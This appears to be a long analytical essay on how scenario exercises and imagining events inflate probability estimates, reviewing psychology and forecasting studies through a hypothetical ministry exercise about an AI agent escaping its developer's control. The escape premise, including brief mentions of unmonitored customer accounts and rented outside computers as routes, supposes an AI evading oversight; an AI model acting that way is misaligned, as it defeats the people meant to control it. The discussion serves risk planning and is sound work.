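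People's judgements can depend on how easily examples come to mind, as well as on what those examples are. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe an earlier experiment in which people recalled either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six, because the last few examples were hard to find. When the experimenters led people to blame the difficulty on music playing in the room, those who recalled twelve rated themselves as more assertive.

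A second explanation is that people who assume an event think of reasons it would happen. Someone who explains how Carter could win comes up with arguments for his victory and later remembers them more readily than arguments for Ford's. Carroll tested this by asking some students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it. Their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it. But students who only imagined the outcome may have thought of reasons without being asked, so the result doesn't show that reasons are unimportant.

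Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed such experiments and proposed a simpler cause. To imagine or explain an event, people temporarily treat it as true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. Koehler argued that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, and that other possibilities lose out in three ways:

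- They see the problem differently. The ministry's officials start to think in terms of "the escape" and "everything else", and few of them think about what everything else includes.
- They judge evidence differently. An official remembers that a developer left a server open to the internet last year. This fits an escape, but it might fit 18 months without one equally well, in which case it is not evidence for either.
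- They look for different information. The officials ask how the developer's monitoring could fail, and nobody asks how often it has worked.

In their study of inflated conditional predictions, Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) also report that merely specifying an outcome makes it seem more likely. They report that this bias is particularly strong when people first imagine or explain the outcome.

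A related account from philosophy applies to imagining but not to supposing in general. In *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, Rivadulla-Duró argues that imagining something as if perceiving it inclines people to believe it, much as seeing it would. On this view, a mock news bulletin could persuade the officials when a one-sentence premise would not, whereas Koehler's account implies that the premise would be enough.

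The three psychological explanations also lead to different predictions about an exercise:

| What the organiser does | If ease of imagining is the cause | If finding causes is the cause | If treating the event as true is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a vivid bulletin about the aftermath | Estimates rise more than without it | No extra rise, because the bulletin does not show how the agent got out | Little extra rise |
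| Reads out the bare premise and discusses only legal powers | Little or no rise | Little or no rise | Estimates rise |
| Asks each official for twelve ways an agent could escape, instead of two | Estimates may be lower, because the last few are hard to find | Estimates are higher if the extra ways are convincing | Estimates rise in both cases |

The middle row matters most to an organiser who wants to set aside the question of whether the event is plausible. If Koehler is right, agreeing not to dispute the escape is enough to raise officials' estimates of its likelihood, and plain language will not prevent this. The illness that was hard to imagine is a problem for his account, since students who tried to imagine catching it were presumably treating it as true. Koehler could reply that people also consider how well a hypothesis explains what they know, and that an illness they cannot picture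 explains very little. But if that reply is right, assuming an event is not always enough to raise confidence in it.

More than one explanation could be correct. Szpunar and Schacter found that the students whose plausibility ratings rose most with repetition also tended to report the largest rises in ease (correlation 0.42), detail (0.38) and emotional arousal (0.59). The experiment had only 30 students and did not vary the three separately, so it cannot show which of them matters. Ease has the most direct evidence, because other experiments changed how easy the task was and judgements changed with it. Koehler's account has less direct support, but it more closely describes what an organiser asks officials to do. The organiser should therefore not assume that a dry exercise will leave their estimates unchanged.

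### When the rise is an error

Sometimes an official is right to raise her estimate. Suppose her original 3% combined a 2% chance of an escape by routes she knew about and a 1% chance of one by routes she had not thought of. During the session a colleague asks whether an agent could escape through a customer's account, and the developer later confirms that nobody monitors those accounts. She puts the chance of an escape by this route at 1.5%.

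She should not add 1.5% to 3%, because her allowance for unknown routes already covered part of that 1.5%. If she keeps 0.7% for routes that are still unknown, her new estimate is 2% + 1.5% + 0.7%, or 4.2%, assuming that the chance of escapes by two routes at once is negligible. The exercise prompted her colleague's question, but the rise is justified by what she learned about the developer, which was true before the exercise began.

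Carroll's students had no such justification, because the researcher chose which candidate each of them would imagine, and his choice had no connection with how Americans would vote. The ministry could see the same error by tossing a coin to divide its officials into two groups. One group supposes that an agent escapes, and the other supposes that 18 months pass without an escape. If the first group then puts the chance of an escape at 5% and the second puts it at 2%, and neither has learned anything the other hasn't, the difference comes from the scenario each was assigned. Officials who play only the escape scenario cannot see this effect, because they have no estimate from the other group to compare with their own.

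In a real exercise, though, somebody usually chooses the scenario for a reason. Learning that reason would give the officials evidence if the ministry chose the escape because a developer had privately reported a near miss, but not if the organiser chose it because it makes for a lively session. An official who is more worried because "they must know something" can ask why they chose it.

She can test her new estimate by writing down what raised it and checking whether that is a claim about the world that would also persuade a colleague who had spent the day on the opposite scenario. "Nobody monitors customers' accounts" passes if it is true and she had not already allowed for it. The colleague would not be persuaded by "I can see exactly how it would happen", because he can see just as clearly how 18 months could pass without an escape.

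The organiser can also look for a pattern across several sessions. Suppose that, before an exercise, the ministry thinks there is a 25% chance of finding a serious route that it had overlooked. If it finds one, its estimate should rise to 6%, and if it does not, its estimate should fall to 2%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, is the estimate it started with:

0.25 × 6% + 0.75 × 2% = 3%

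This must hold for anyone whose probabilities are consistent. If an official is certain before the session that it will raise her estimate, her estimate should already be higher. On these figures, three out of four exercises should leave officials slightly less worried, because they looked for a serious new route and did not find one. If ten ministries run the exercise and every estimate rises, they may all have found the same unexpected weakness, perhaps in software that every developer uses. If they haven't, the exercise itself is probably pushing the estimates up.

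In Szpunar and Schacter's experiment, repeated imagining made negative events seem more plausible, a rise that would be hard to justify. Students were told to imagine each event as they had the day before, without adding details, so repetition gave them no new information. After one imagining that day, they thought negative events less plausible than neutral ones. This matched the expectations of 15 of them, who said that 18% of their experiences over the next five years would be negative and 44% neutral. After four imaginings, the difference in plausibility had disappeared.

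An unjustified rise in someone's estimate can still bring it closer to the truth. If the real chance of an escape is 6%, an official who moves from 3% to 5% because of a vivid bulletin has become more accurate by luck. The same bulletin might make a colleague less accurate by moving them from 10% to 13%. Todd's finding that experts and superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress is a reason to revise forecasts of progress, but it does not justify trusting whatever estimate people reach after an exercise.

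In the COVID-19 work described in Bulley's *Risks real and imagined* (2021), some participants chose four people they might invite to dinner, then imagined an evening that led to their own infection and a loved one's hospitalisation. Others imagined a fictional or unrelated story. Participants also estimated risks as numbers and received feedback. They rated how risky various activities were at the start, after the exercise and one to three weeks later. According to MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*, combining the imagined consequences with real local figures made risk perceptions more realistic, both in people who had been too relaxed and in those who had been too worried. The improvement persisted in the later ratings.

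Vivid imagining therefore doesn't have to raise everyone's estimate if people also receive a figure they have reason to trust. The ministry has nothing like a local infection rate for escaping agents, so its officials would have to rely on much weaker evidence, such as how often developers have lost control of agents in the past. Thinking through other outcomes may also help.

### Recent evidence about AI and other risks

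Three studies published in 2026 did not test whether supposing an AI disaster makes people judge it more probable, though readers could easily mistake them for measurements of the imagination effect in something like an AI exercise.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes readers' opinions. They found little sign that it does. To check that their questionnaire could detect a change, they gave a separate group, called the Doomsday condition, excerpts from three articles about severe AI risks. One of the articles compared the power of future AI to that of nuclear weapons. The analysis included 97 readers from this group.

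After reading, these people had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion with how well they fit no change. The data favoured a change by about 147,000 to 1 for social impact and 37 to 1 for safety testing. The data were inconclusive on whether readers had become more worried that humans would lose control of AI, the opinion closest to the ministry's premise.

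The safety-testing result is also weaker than it looks. The questions after the reading were different from those before it, so some of the change could have come from the later questions being harder to answer optimistically. The analysis of this condition compared readers' answers with their own earlier ones, not with those of people who had read something else. The articles also asserted that AI is dangerous, while an exercise organiser asks people to assume an event without claiming that it will happen.

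Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used much stronger designs. *The As-If Machine* reports two preregistered randomised experiments with software that asks participants about their lives, then writes the opening of a story in which a chosen event affects them personally. Participants continue the story for six or seven minutes while an AI model offers short suggestions, which they can accept or ignore. In the first experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about cuts to American science funding that left the participant waiting 14 months to see a specialist. In the second, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites.

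In each experiment, one comparison group read a story by an expert on the same general subject, and another used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table gives the differences in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the issue felt | Expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the issue felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
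| Support for relevant policies | Expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for relevant policies | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The experiments show that writing a personal story can make a distant problem feel closer and, in the satellite case, can change what people want the government to do. They do not show that participants thought the event was more likely. Participants answered questions about closeness, such as whether they could imagine effects on themselves and whether the issue was relevant to their lives. They also answered questions about spending priorities and, for satellites, voting intentions, but none about the probability of a satellite attack. Psychologists often count low probability as a kind of psychological distance, so a reader could easily take "closer" to mean "more likely".

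People can also support more spending without thinking an event more likely. Of the participants who described what had worked well in the satellite story, about 35% mentioned discovering how much they or their daily life relied on satellites, often for card payments. That discovery affects how large they think the loss would be. If the ministry's officials discover that an escape would cost twice as much as they had thought, the threshold probability for the agreement with cloud companies halves, so they could reasonably want the agreement more without thinking an escape more likely. An organiser who sees support for spending rise after an exercise therefore needs to ask separately about the event's probability and its consequences.

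In the satellite experiment, 29 of the 78 substantive complaints were that the story was implausible, and one participant called it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Even so, policy support changed more on average than in the science funding experiment, where fewer people made that complaint. Letting players object to a premise may therefore not stop it from influencing the group, although the results don't show whether the people who objected changed their own views.

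The comparison with the expert's story is also limited because, for science funding, that story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, so the two groups encountered different events as well as different storytelling. Both experiments were about unwelcome futures, and the researchers measured all the outcomes immediately afterwards. They also did not test the parts of the software separately, so the effect could come from the personal details, the opening scene or the act of writing.

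Kestin and Soares (2026) did ask for a probability in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match the before-and-after answers of 89.

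Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoint of each range. This makes the change look larger than it was for most people, because a median can move by a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times.

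The change also depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 respondents who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was three points. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimate and none raised it, but ten people are too few to establish a trend. The As-If Machine also tended to have larger effects on people who knew less about the subject. Organisers can therefore expect estimates to change more when players are new to AI risk than when they are specialists, whether or not the change is justified.

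The Harvard result is poor evidence for the imagination effect, because the event gave people arguments. Hearing a sound argument for the first time is a reason to change an estimate, and the survey does not show which respondents changed theirs for that reason and which were merely affected by the mood of the room. It had no control group, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some respondents may have felt social pressure to give higher figures, although the poll was anonymous. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. Their median estimate before the event was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

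The respondents were asked to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers were conditional probabilities, not estimates of the overall probability of extinction or disempowerment. Suppose a respondent answers 70%, thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will intervene effectively, and puts the risk at 10% if they do. Her overall estimate is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10%, or 40%. If she became more confident during the event that governments would intervene effectively, her overall estimate could have fallen while her survey answer rose.

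## Comparing several scenarios without inflating them all

If spending a day on one imagined escape makes officials think an escape is more likely, an obvious remedy is to have them imagine other futures too. The ministry could spend a quarter of the day on each of four scenarios: an escape, an AI-assisted cyberattack, a fault in the AI that hospitals use, and 18 months in which nothing serious happens. Scenario planners often recommend such a set to correct overconfidence, because people who have imagined several futures should be less sure of any one of them. But the officials may also come to think each scenario is more likely as they imagine it. If only one of the outcomes can happen, they can't be right about all four, because raising the probability of one means lowering the probability of the others.

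### When the parts seem likelier than the whole

Suppose the organiser surveys officials in several ministries. She asks one group how likely AI is to cause a serious failure, one costing the country at least £500 million, in the next 18 months. She asks five other equally well-informed groups about one kind of failure each. Their questions concern only the first serious failure, so at most one of the five possibilities can come true.

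| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause a serious failure? | 10% |
| Will the first one be an escaped agent? | 3% |
| Will it be an AI-assisted attack on payments? | 5% |
| Will it be a fault in hospital AI? | 4% |
| Will it be a market crash caused by AI trading programs? | 4% |
| Will it be some other serious AI failure? | 3% |
| Total for the five kinds | 19% |

The five kinds cover every possible first failure, so their total should be 10%. Psychologists call judgements like these subadditive, meaning that people judge the whole less likely than the sum of its parts.

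Tversky and Koehler explained the pattern in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. Someone who weighs a hypothesis A against its alternative B judges

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

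If "a serious AI failure" has a support of 1 and "no serious AI failure" has a support of 9, the officials answer 1/10, or 10%. Unpacking A into specific cases A₁ and A₂ tends to add support:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

In the survey, "an escaped agent" has a support of 0.3 against 9.7 for everything else, which gives a probability of 3%. The supports for the five kinds add up to 1.9, nearly twice the support of 1 for the general phrase "a serious AI failure". An official who reads "hospital AI" may remember a faulty scanning tool that the general phrase did not bring to mind. Officials may also count the same evidence more than once. A careless developer makes both an escape and a cyberattack seem more likely, and the group asked about one does not subtract what the other group has already counted. If the organiser named all five kinds in a single question, their joint support would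 be between 1 and 1.9, and the answer would be between 10% and 17%.

Unpacking the alternative has the opposite effect. The organiser could describe several ways for the 18 months to pass without a serious failure: developers catch their agents in testing, banks block the attacks, doctors notice the hospital errors. If that raised the support for "no serious AI failure" from 9 to 15, the judged probability of a failure would fall from 10% to about 6%. An organiser who writes three detailed disaster scenarios and a single line about 18 quiet months has unpacked only the failures.

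Tversky and Koehler found that subadditivity is weaker when people estimate frequencies, which is another reason to ask about 1,000 ministries instead of asking for a percentage. Their theory also implies that two complementary judgements, such as "an agent escapes" and "no agent escapes", add up to 100%. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments in which such pairs came to more than 100% and others in which they came to less. An organiser should check the total even when there are only two possibilities.

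As with the Istanbul forecasts, the lower figure is not necessarily better, because the group that answered the general question may have forgotten real dangers.

### Causes that people forget

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a branch is missing. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays each branch caused. One group saw the full tree, which had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw only three of the named branches, plus "all other problems".

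Students who saw a shortened tree should have moved the missing causes into the last branch. They moved only a small part of them, as the figures in Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, show:

| Who answered, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree, if nothing had been forgotten | "Other" on the short tree, actual answer |
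|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students assigned the rest to the branches that remained. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43% among students who saw it on a short tree. In a follow-up study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start.

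The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students to what was missing, which is a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", compared with 16% for students who saw the same short tree. The comparison is rough because only 29 mechanics took part, but it suggests that experience helps without solving the problem. The table also compares the groups only with each other. The researchers did not check the answers against garage records, so we don't know whether the full tree led to accurate shares.

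The study also found an unpacking effect. People gave a branch more importance when the researchers presented it as two, but adding detail within the branches made little difference. For a scenario writer, this suggests that the number of separate entries on her list may matter more than the length of each.

Leaving causes off the list could cost the ministry money. Its writer assumed that 60% of escapes would happen through a misconfigured test server, and an alarm on those servers looks worthwhile partly because of that figure. The figure is probably too high if she estimated it from a list that named only the test server, stolen passwords and "other". She would do better to name customers' accounts, dishonest employees and software suppliers as well, since "other" does not remind anyone of them.

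Slovic and colleagues also list causes that experts tend to overlook, including human error and the failure of several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because nobody had separated their electrical cables. The ministry might find that it stores its emergency plan, contact list and backup telephone service with the same cloud company, and that the agent has just entered that company's machines.

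### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

When cases are spelled out, people overlook fewer causes, but the total probability they assign may grow beyond what the evidence supports. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that this inflation can be large, even among experts. He spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to Collins's notes on the book, also titled *Expert Political judgment*, the experts usually rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. They did little better than someone who gave every outcome an equal chance.

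Tetlock then tested whether scenarios would help, using the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. *Mind Wide Open*, a summary of these experiments by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes the results:

1. Experts judged the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Their totals came to about 100%.
2. They imagined a wide range of scenarios, working from a general possibility to more specific ones. For Canada, they might start with Quebec's secession and go on to Alberta flirting with the United States while the Maritime provinces cling to Ontario.
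3. They judged the probabilities again. Every outcome now seemed likelier, and for Canada the average expert's total was 158%.

Tetlock's explanation is close to support theory. He wrote that as the stories become more specific and vivid, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus".

In an invented example, an expert first gives Canada an 80% chance of staying whole, a 15% chance of losing only Quebec and a 5% chance of breaking up further. After the exercise she says 82%, 46% and 30%, which add up to 158%. That total must be a mistake. If she believed these figures, she would think it fair to pay £82, £46 and £30 for three tickets that each pay £100 if the matching outcome happens. She would spend £158 and be certain to receive only £100.

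The exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. This is weaker evidence than the totals, since a total of 158% would have been wrong whatever happened in Canada. Canada stayed together, but Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so one country's history cannot show whether a higher estimate was foolish.

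Tetlock divides experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, and foxes, who combine many smaller ideas and change their minds more readily. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the scenarios most misled foxes who were judging their own specialty. Hedgehogs tended to dismiss odd possibilities and so gave them less weight. Specialists were probably misled because they knew enough to make each story convincing, and foxes because they were more willing to imagine how each story could happen.

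An organiser should therefore not rely on expertise to protect players from inflated estimates. At the Harvard event on AI risk, people who had heard a lot about the subject changed their estimates less than newcomers did, but many of them already knew the arguments they were hearing. Tetlock's specialists used their own knowledge to build new stories, which is closer to what an AI specialist does when an organiser asks for five ways an agent could escape.

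Tetlock later helped to test a form of scenario training. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario training took about 45 minutes and taught people to generate more futures. As a safeguard, it also warned them against predicting too much change and against assigning probabilities that add up to more than 100% across a complete set of mutually exclusive outcomes. Over the next year, people who received it forecast more accurately than untrained people, but less accurately than those trained in probability, who had learned about reference classes (how often similar things have happened before) and other rules of probability.

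So considering more futures need not make forecasts worse. However, Mellers and colleagues tested the encouragement and the warnings together, so they could not tell which helped. Most of their questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date, also had only two possible answers. Support theory predicts little inflation of probabilities for such questions, so the tournament was a mild test of the problem Tetlock had found in judgements about Canada.

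### Wider ranges and worse forecasts

Other evidence supports scenario planning. *Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments in which MBA students estimated quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. For each quantity, they gave a confidence range, the low and high figures between which they expected it to fall. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios.

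Wider ranges are often an improvement, because people's ranges are usually too narrow. Slovic and colleagues describe experiments in which people gave ranges that they thought had a 98% chance of containing the true value. The true value fell outside those ranges 20% to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%. If an official is almost certain that containing an escaped agent would take between three and nine days, a scenario in which it takes five weeks could usefully make her less sure.

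Schoemaker thought that scenarios work by using one bias to offset another. A detailed story makes an unusual outcome seem likelier than it should, as in the conjunction fallacy, and this counters people's tendency to be too sure of the usual outcome. On this account, Schoemaker's students and Tetlock's experts may have reacted to scenarios in the same way but answered different kinds of question. The students gave a low and a high figure, so they could put more weight on extremes without contradicting themselves, whereas the experts gave a separate probability for every outcome and could raise them all until the total exceeded 100%.

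Schoemaker had no control group, but Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) did, and they found the reverse. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast social trends, such as Chicago's murder rate, over five decades. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none. The undergraduates also probably knew less about murder rates than Schoemaker's MBA students knew about their chosen business questions, so the control group may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

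Organisers who want balance often pair a best case with a worst case. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested this pairing with 68 business students in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*. Each student saw 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets, forecast demand for the following week and decided how many of each to produce. Some also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for every product, in either mild or strong language. The researchers had generated the demand figures randomly around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

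| | No scenarios | Mild pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecasting error (units) | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Expected sales from production decisions (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |

The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. Almost all the students underestimated how much demand varied, with or without them.

The two scenarios did not cancel out, apparently because students believed whichever one matched the latest week. Even without scenarios, people read too much into the last figure in a series. If demand had just risen by chance, the optimistic scenario gave students a reason to expect the rise to continue, and they seem to have discounted the pessimistic one. Students still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting. High ratings from participants are therefore poor evidence that scenarios improved their judgement.

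The study's scenarios could not help with the forecasts, because demand was random and the stories contained no information about it. A scenario in an AI exercise may contain something true and relevant, such as the fact that nobody monitors customers' accounts, but the officials could still make the students' mistake. If a newspaper reports an AI accident on the morning of the session, they may take the worst case seriously and ignore the best case.

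### A day with transport experts

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, studied experts whose advice mattered to American transport agencies. The agencies invited shippers, carriers, planners and others to full-day workshops on which roads, railways and ports to build over 30 years. Each expert read about one scenario beforehand, then spent the morning watching a video about it and discussing it with a group. In the afternoon, everyone saw the other scenarios and heard how the investments had fared in them.

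The researchers measured the experts' confidence in their recommendations at two of the three workshops. At one, held at a port, average confidence was 81.1% before the scenarios and 81.4% afterwards. The experts still changed 70% of their judgements about particular investments, by altering either the recommendation or their confidence in it, but the increases and decreases in confidence balanced out.

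Spending a morning on a single scenario had pushed the experts' judgements in a predictable direction. When they changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if their group had found it useful in its scenario, and 69% were against it if the group had found it wasteful. The same experts had voted on what counted as useful, so part of this pattern may only show that they were consistent over a morning. Still, officials in a ministry that plays only the escape scenario could easily come away favouring whatever works well in an escape.

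In the third workshop, Phadnis and colleagues asked 27 experts to choose between more and less flexible ways of funding 13 types of infrastructure. Experts chose the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% after seeing all the scenarios. Setting money aside without naming the project makes sense for people who do not know which future they will face, even if they consider no particular future more likely. None of the workshops had a control group, so some experts might have changed their answers after a day of ordinary discussion without scenarios.

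### Which study is most like an AI exercise

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked people to judge different things:

| Study | Participants | What they judged | After the scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's Canada experiment | Experts | Probability of each outcome | Total of 158% |
| Schoemaker | MBA students | Range for a business figure | Wider ranges |
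| Goodwin and colleagues | Business students | Next week's demand | Larger errors, no less overconfidence |
| Phadnis and colleagues | Transport experts | Whether to invest | Many changed judgements, no overall change in confidence |

The transport workshops are most like an AI tabletop in how they ran. Invited experts read a briefing, spent hours working through a scenario and advised a real organisation on what to do. The results are somewhat reassuring for an organiser who only wants to know which measures the ministry should consider. But Phadnis and colleagues never asked how probable the scenarios were. "Confidence" in their study meant how sure an expert was that an agency should build a railway, so the steady average is not evidence that the scenarios left beliefs about the future unchanged.

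Tetlock's experiments are the closest match for that question. His experts judged rare, dramatic events that could come about in many ways, with little past experience to guide them, and an escape is the same kind of event. An organiser who ends a session by asking for the probability of each scenario should expect a similar result unless she takes precautions.

Neither group consisted of security officials under pressure, who may react differently. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, notes that researchers often study students or the general public because officials rarely state their uncertainty and many of their important judgements are secret. He thinks it is hard to know how far findings from such samples apply to officials. The direction of Tetlock's result is therefore a better guide for the ministry than its size.

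### Comparing scenarios at the ministry

As with a single premise, the simplest precaution is to use the scenarios for questions about how to respond and to get the probabilities from other people. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a proposal from RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, similarly recommends combining scenario planning, which does not show which futures are more likely, with crowd forecasts on narrow, carefully defined questions. The crowd could still be wrong, since *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* found fundamental weaknesses in every forecasting method it reviewed, including expert judgement and prediction markets.

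If the organiser needs probabilities from the officials themselves, she can ask them to imagine 1,000 versions of the next 18 months and divide those versions among a list of outcomes. Each version should fit exactly one outcome, so the list should include "no serious failure". Overlapping scenarios would make the check unreliable. An escape and a cyberattack can both happen, for example, so their separate probabilities can correctly add up to more than the chance that at least one happens.

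Making the answers add up to 1,000 prevents a total of 158%, just as rescaling them afterwards would, but the list still influences the answers. The students in the fault-tree study also had to reach a fixed total, and they still gave too much to the branches they were shown. With five lines for failures and one for a quiet 18 months, officials may take cases from the quiet line to fill the others.

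She can measure this influence by giving two groups different lists. One list divides serious failures into five kinds and has one line for no serious failure. The other has one line for an escape, one for all other serious failures, and three for quieter outcomes: no incidents, incidents that developers contain on their own, and incidents that cost less than £500 million. Suppose officials with the first list put the probability of an escape at 4%, and those with the second put it at 1.5%. If both groups have the same information, the gap comes from the lists or from chance.

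Both answers are above the 1% threshold at which the agreement with the cloud companies is worth its cost, so the gap between them does not affect that decision. But the 3% threshold for preferring the agreement to the fraud defences lies between the two answers. The officials' choice would therefore depend on how someone had worded a list, and they should look for better evidence about escapes before making it.

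## Forecasting under an assumption

The officials can forecast what would follow from an event even if they leave its probability to other people. A reader who sees "30% if A happens" knows that the forecast depends on A. But the 30% may still be wrong, and people tend to set such figures too high.

### Keeping the assumption visible

Suppose the ministry's next exercise assumes that criminals steal a leading developer's AI model within 18 months. Call the theft A. The organiser wants to know how likely it is that a cyberattack will close the emergency departments of at least ten hospitals for a day in the same period. Call that B. Hospitals could suffer such an attack with or without a theft, so the overall probability has two parts:

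P(B) = P(B|A)P(A) + P(B|not A)P(not A)

The officials put P(B|A) at 30% and P(B|not A) at 1%. Security specialists who did not attend the exercise put P(A) at 2%. The result is

P(B) = 0.30 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 1.58%

or about 1.6%. Now suppose the officials supply all three figures themselves, and a day of thinking about the theft has moved their P(A) from 2% to 10%:

P(B) = 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 3.9%

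The overall risk has more than doubled, although nobody has learned anything new about thieves or hospitals. A reader who is given only the 3.9% cannot tell where it came from. If the officials report the three figures separately, she can ask what evidence supports the 10% and replace it with the specialists' 2%.

People who concentrate on A can easily forget the second part of the formula. In the first calculation, 0.98 of the 1.58 percentage points come from futures in which nobody steals the model. Even if nobody could ever steal one, the risk to hospitals would fall only from 1.58% to 1%, so about 63% of it would remain. Officials who had spent the day on the theft might overlook this and recommend guarding AI models more closely.

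Sometimes nobody has good enough evidence to choose a single figure for P(B|A). *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, an American research centre on security and technology, argues that people who assess AI risk mostly face ignorance, not randomness, and that a single probability is not always the best way to express that ignorance. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. In this technique the lower figure is called Belief and the upper one Plausibility, so "plausibility" here means the highest probability that the evidence allows.

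The officials could likewise give a range of 10% to 50% for P(B|A). With P(A) at 2%, the overall probability then ranges only from about 1.2% to 2.0%, because the theft is so unlikely. That is narrow enough for planning the general hospital budget, but someone deciding what to do the morning after a real theft still faces the full range of 10% to 50%.

### Why people set conditional figures too high

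Koriat and colleagues tested conditional predictions on a task with known answers. In a word-association test, a person hears one word and says the first word that comes to mind. Published norms record how often people give each response. The researchers showed 30 students 45 word pairs and asked what percentage of people would say the second word on hearing the first. Every student's average estimate was too high, and the overall average was 49.6%, compared with a true average of 9.4%.

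A weak connection between the words was enough to produce a large error. The students' average estimate was only about 8% for pairs with no recorded association, but 62% for pairs in which 4.4% of people actually gave the second word, and 78% for pairs in which about 24% did. They ranked the pairs fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.64 between their estimates and the true figures. An organiser may therefore have more reason to trust how officials rank consequences by likelihood than the percentages they give.

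The researchers think this happens because seeing an outcome changes how people think about the condition. When students see "chimney" with "smoke", they think of fires, and when they see it with "house", they think of roofs. Each response seems natural, and students hardly weigh one against the other. When different groups of students judged the two most common responses to the same word, their average estimates added up to 143%, although those two responses accounted for only about 40% of actual responses. When the same students judged both, the total was still 129%.

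To test the explanation, the researchers used word pairs with a strong association in only one direction. For example, 92% of people say "cheese" when given "cheddar", but only 5% say "cheddar" when given "cheese". If the outcome affects how people see the condition, the error should be largest when the strong association runs backwards, from the outcome to the condition. Students estimated 81% for forward pairs, such as "cheddar" then "cheese", when the true figure was 60%. They estimated 64% for backward pairs, when the true figure was 2%.

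The same reversal could mislead the ministry. Most agents that rent outside computers are doing ordinary work, but an official who reads about one may immediately think of an escape, because almost every agent that spreads beyond its developer's control will have used outside computers.

Koriat and colleagues then tried to reduce the error by making students think of other responses first. The table shows the results for the backward pairs, where the true figure was 2%.

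| What students did before estimating | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Only looked at the pair | 64% |
| Gave their own response to the first word before seeing the second | 47% |
| Gave two responses of their own before seeing the second | 44% |
| Gave two other responses while looking at the pair | 56% |

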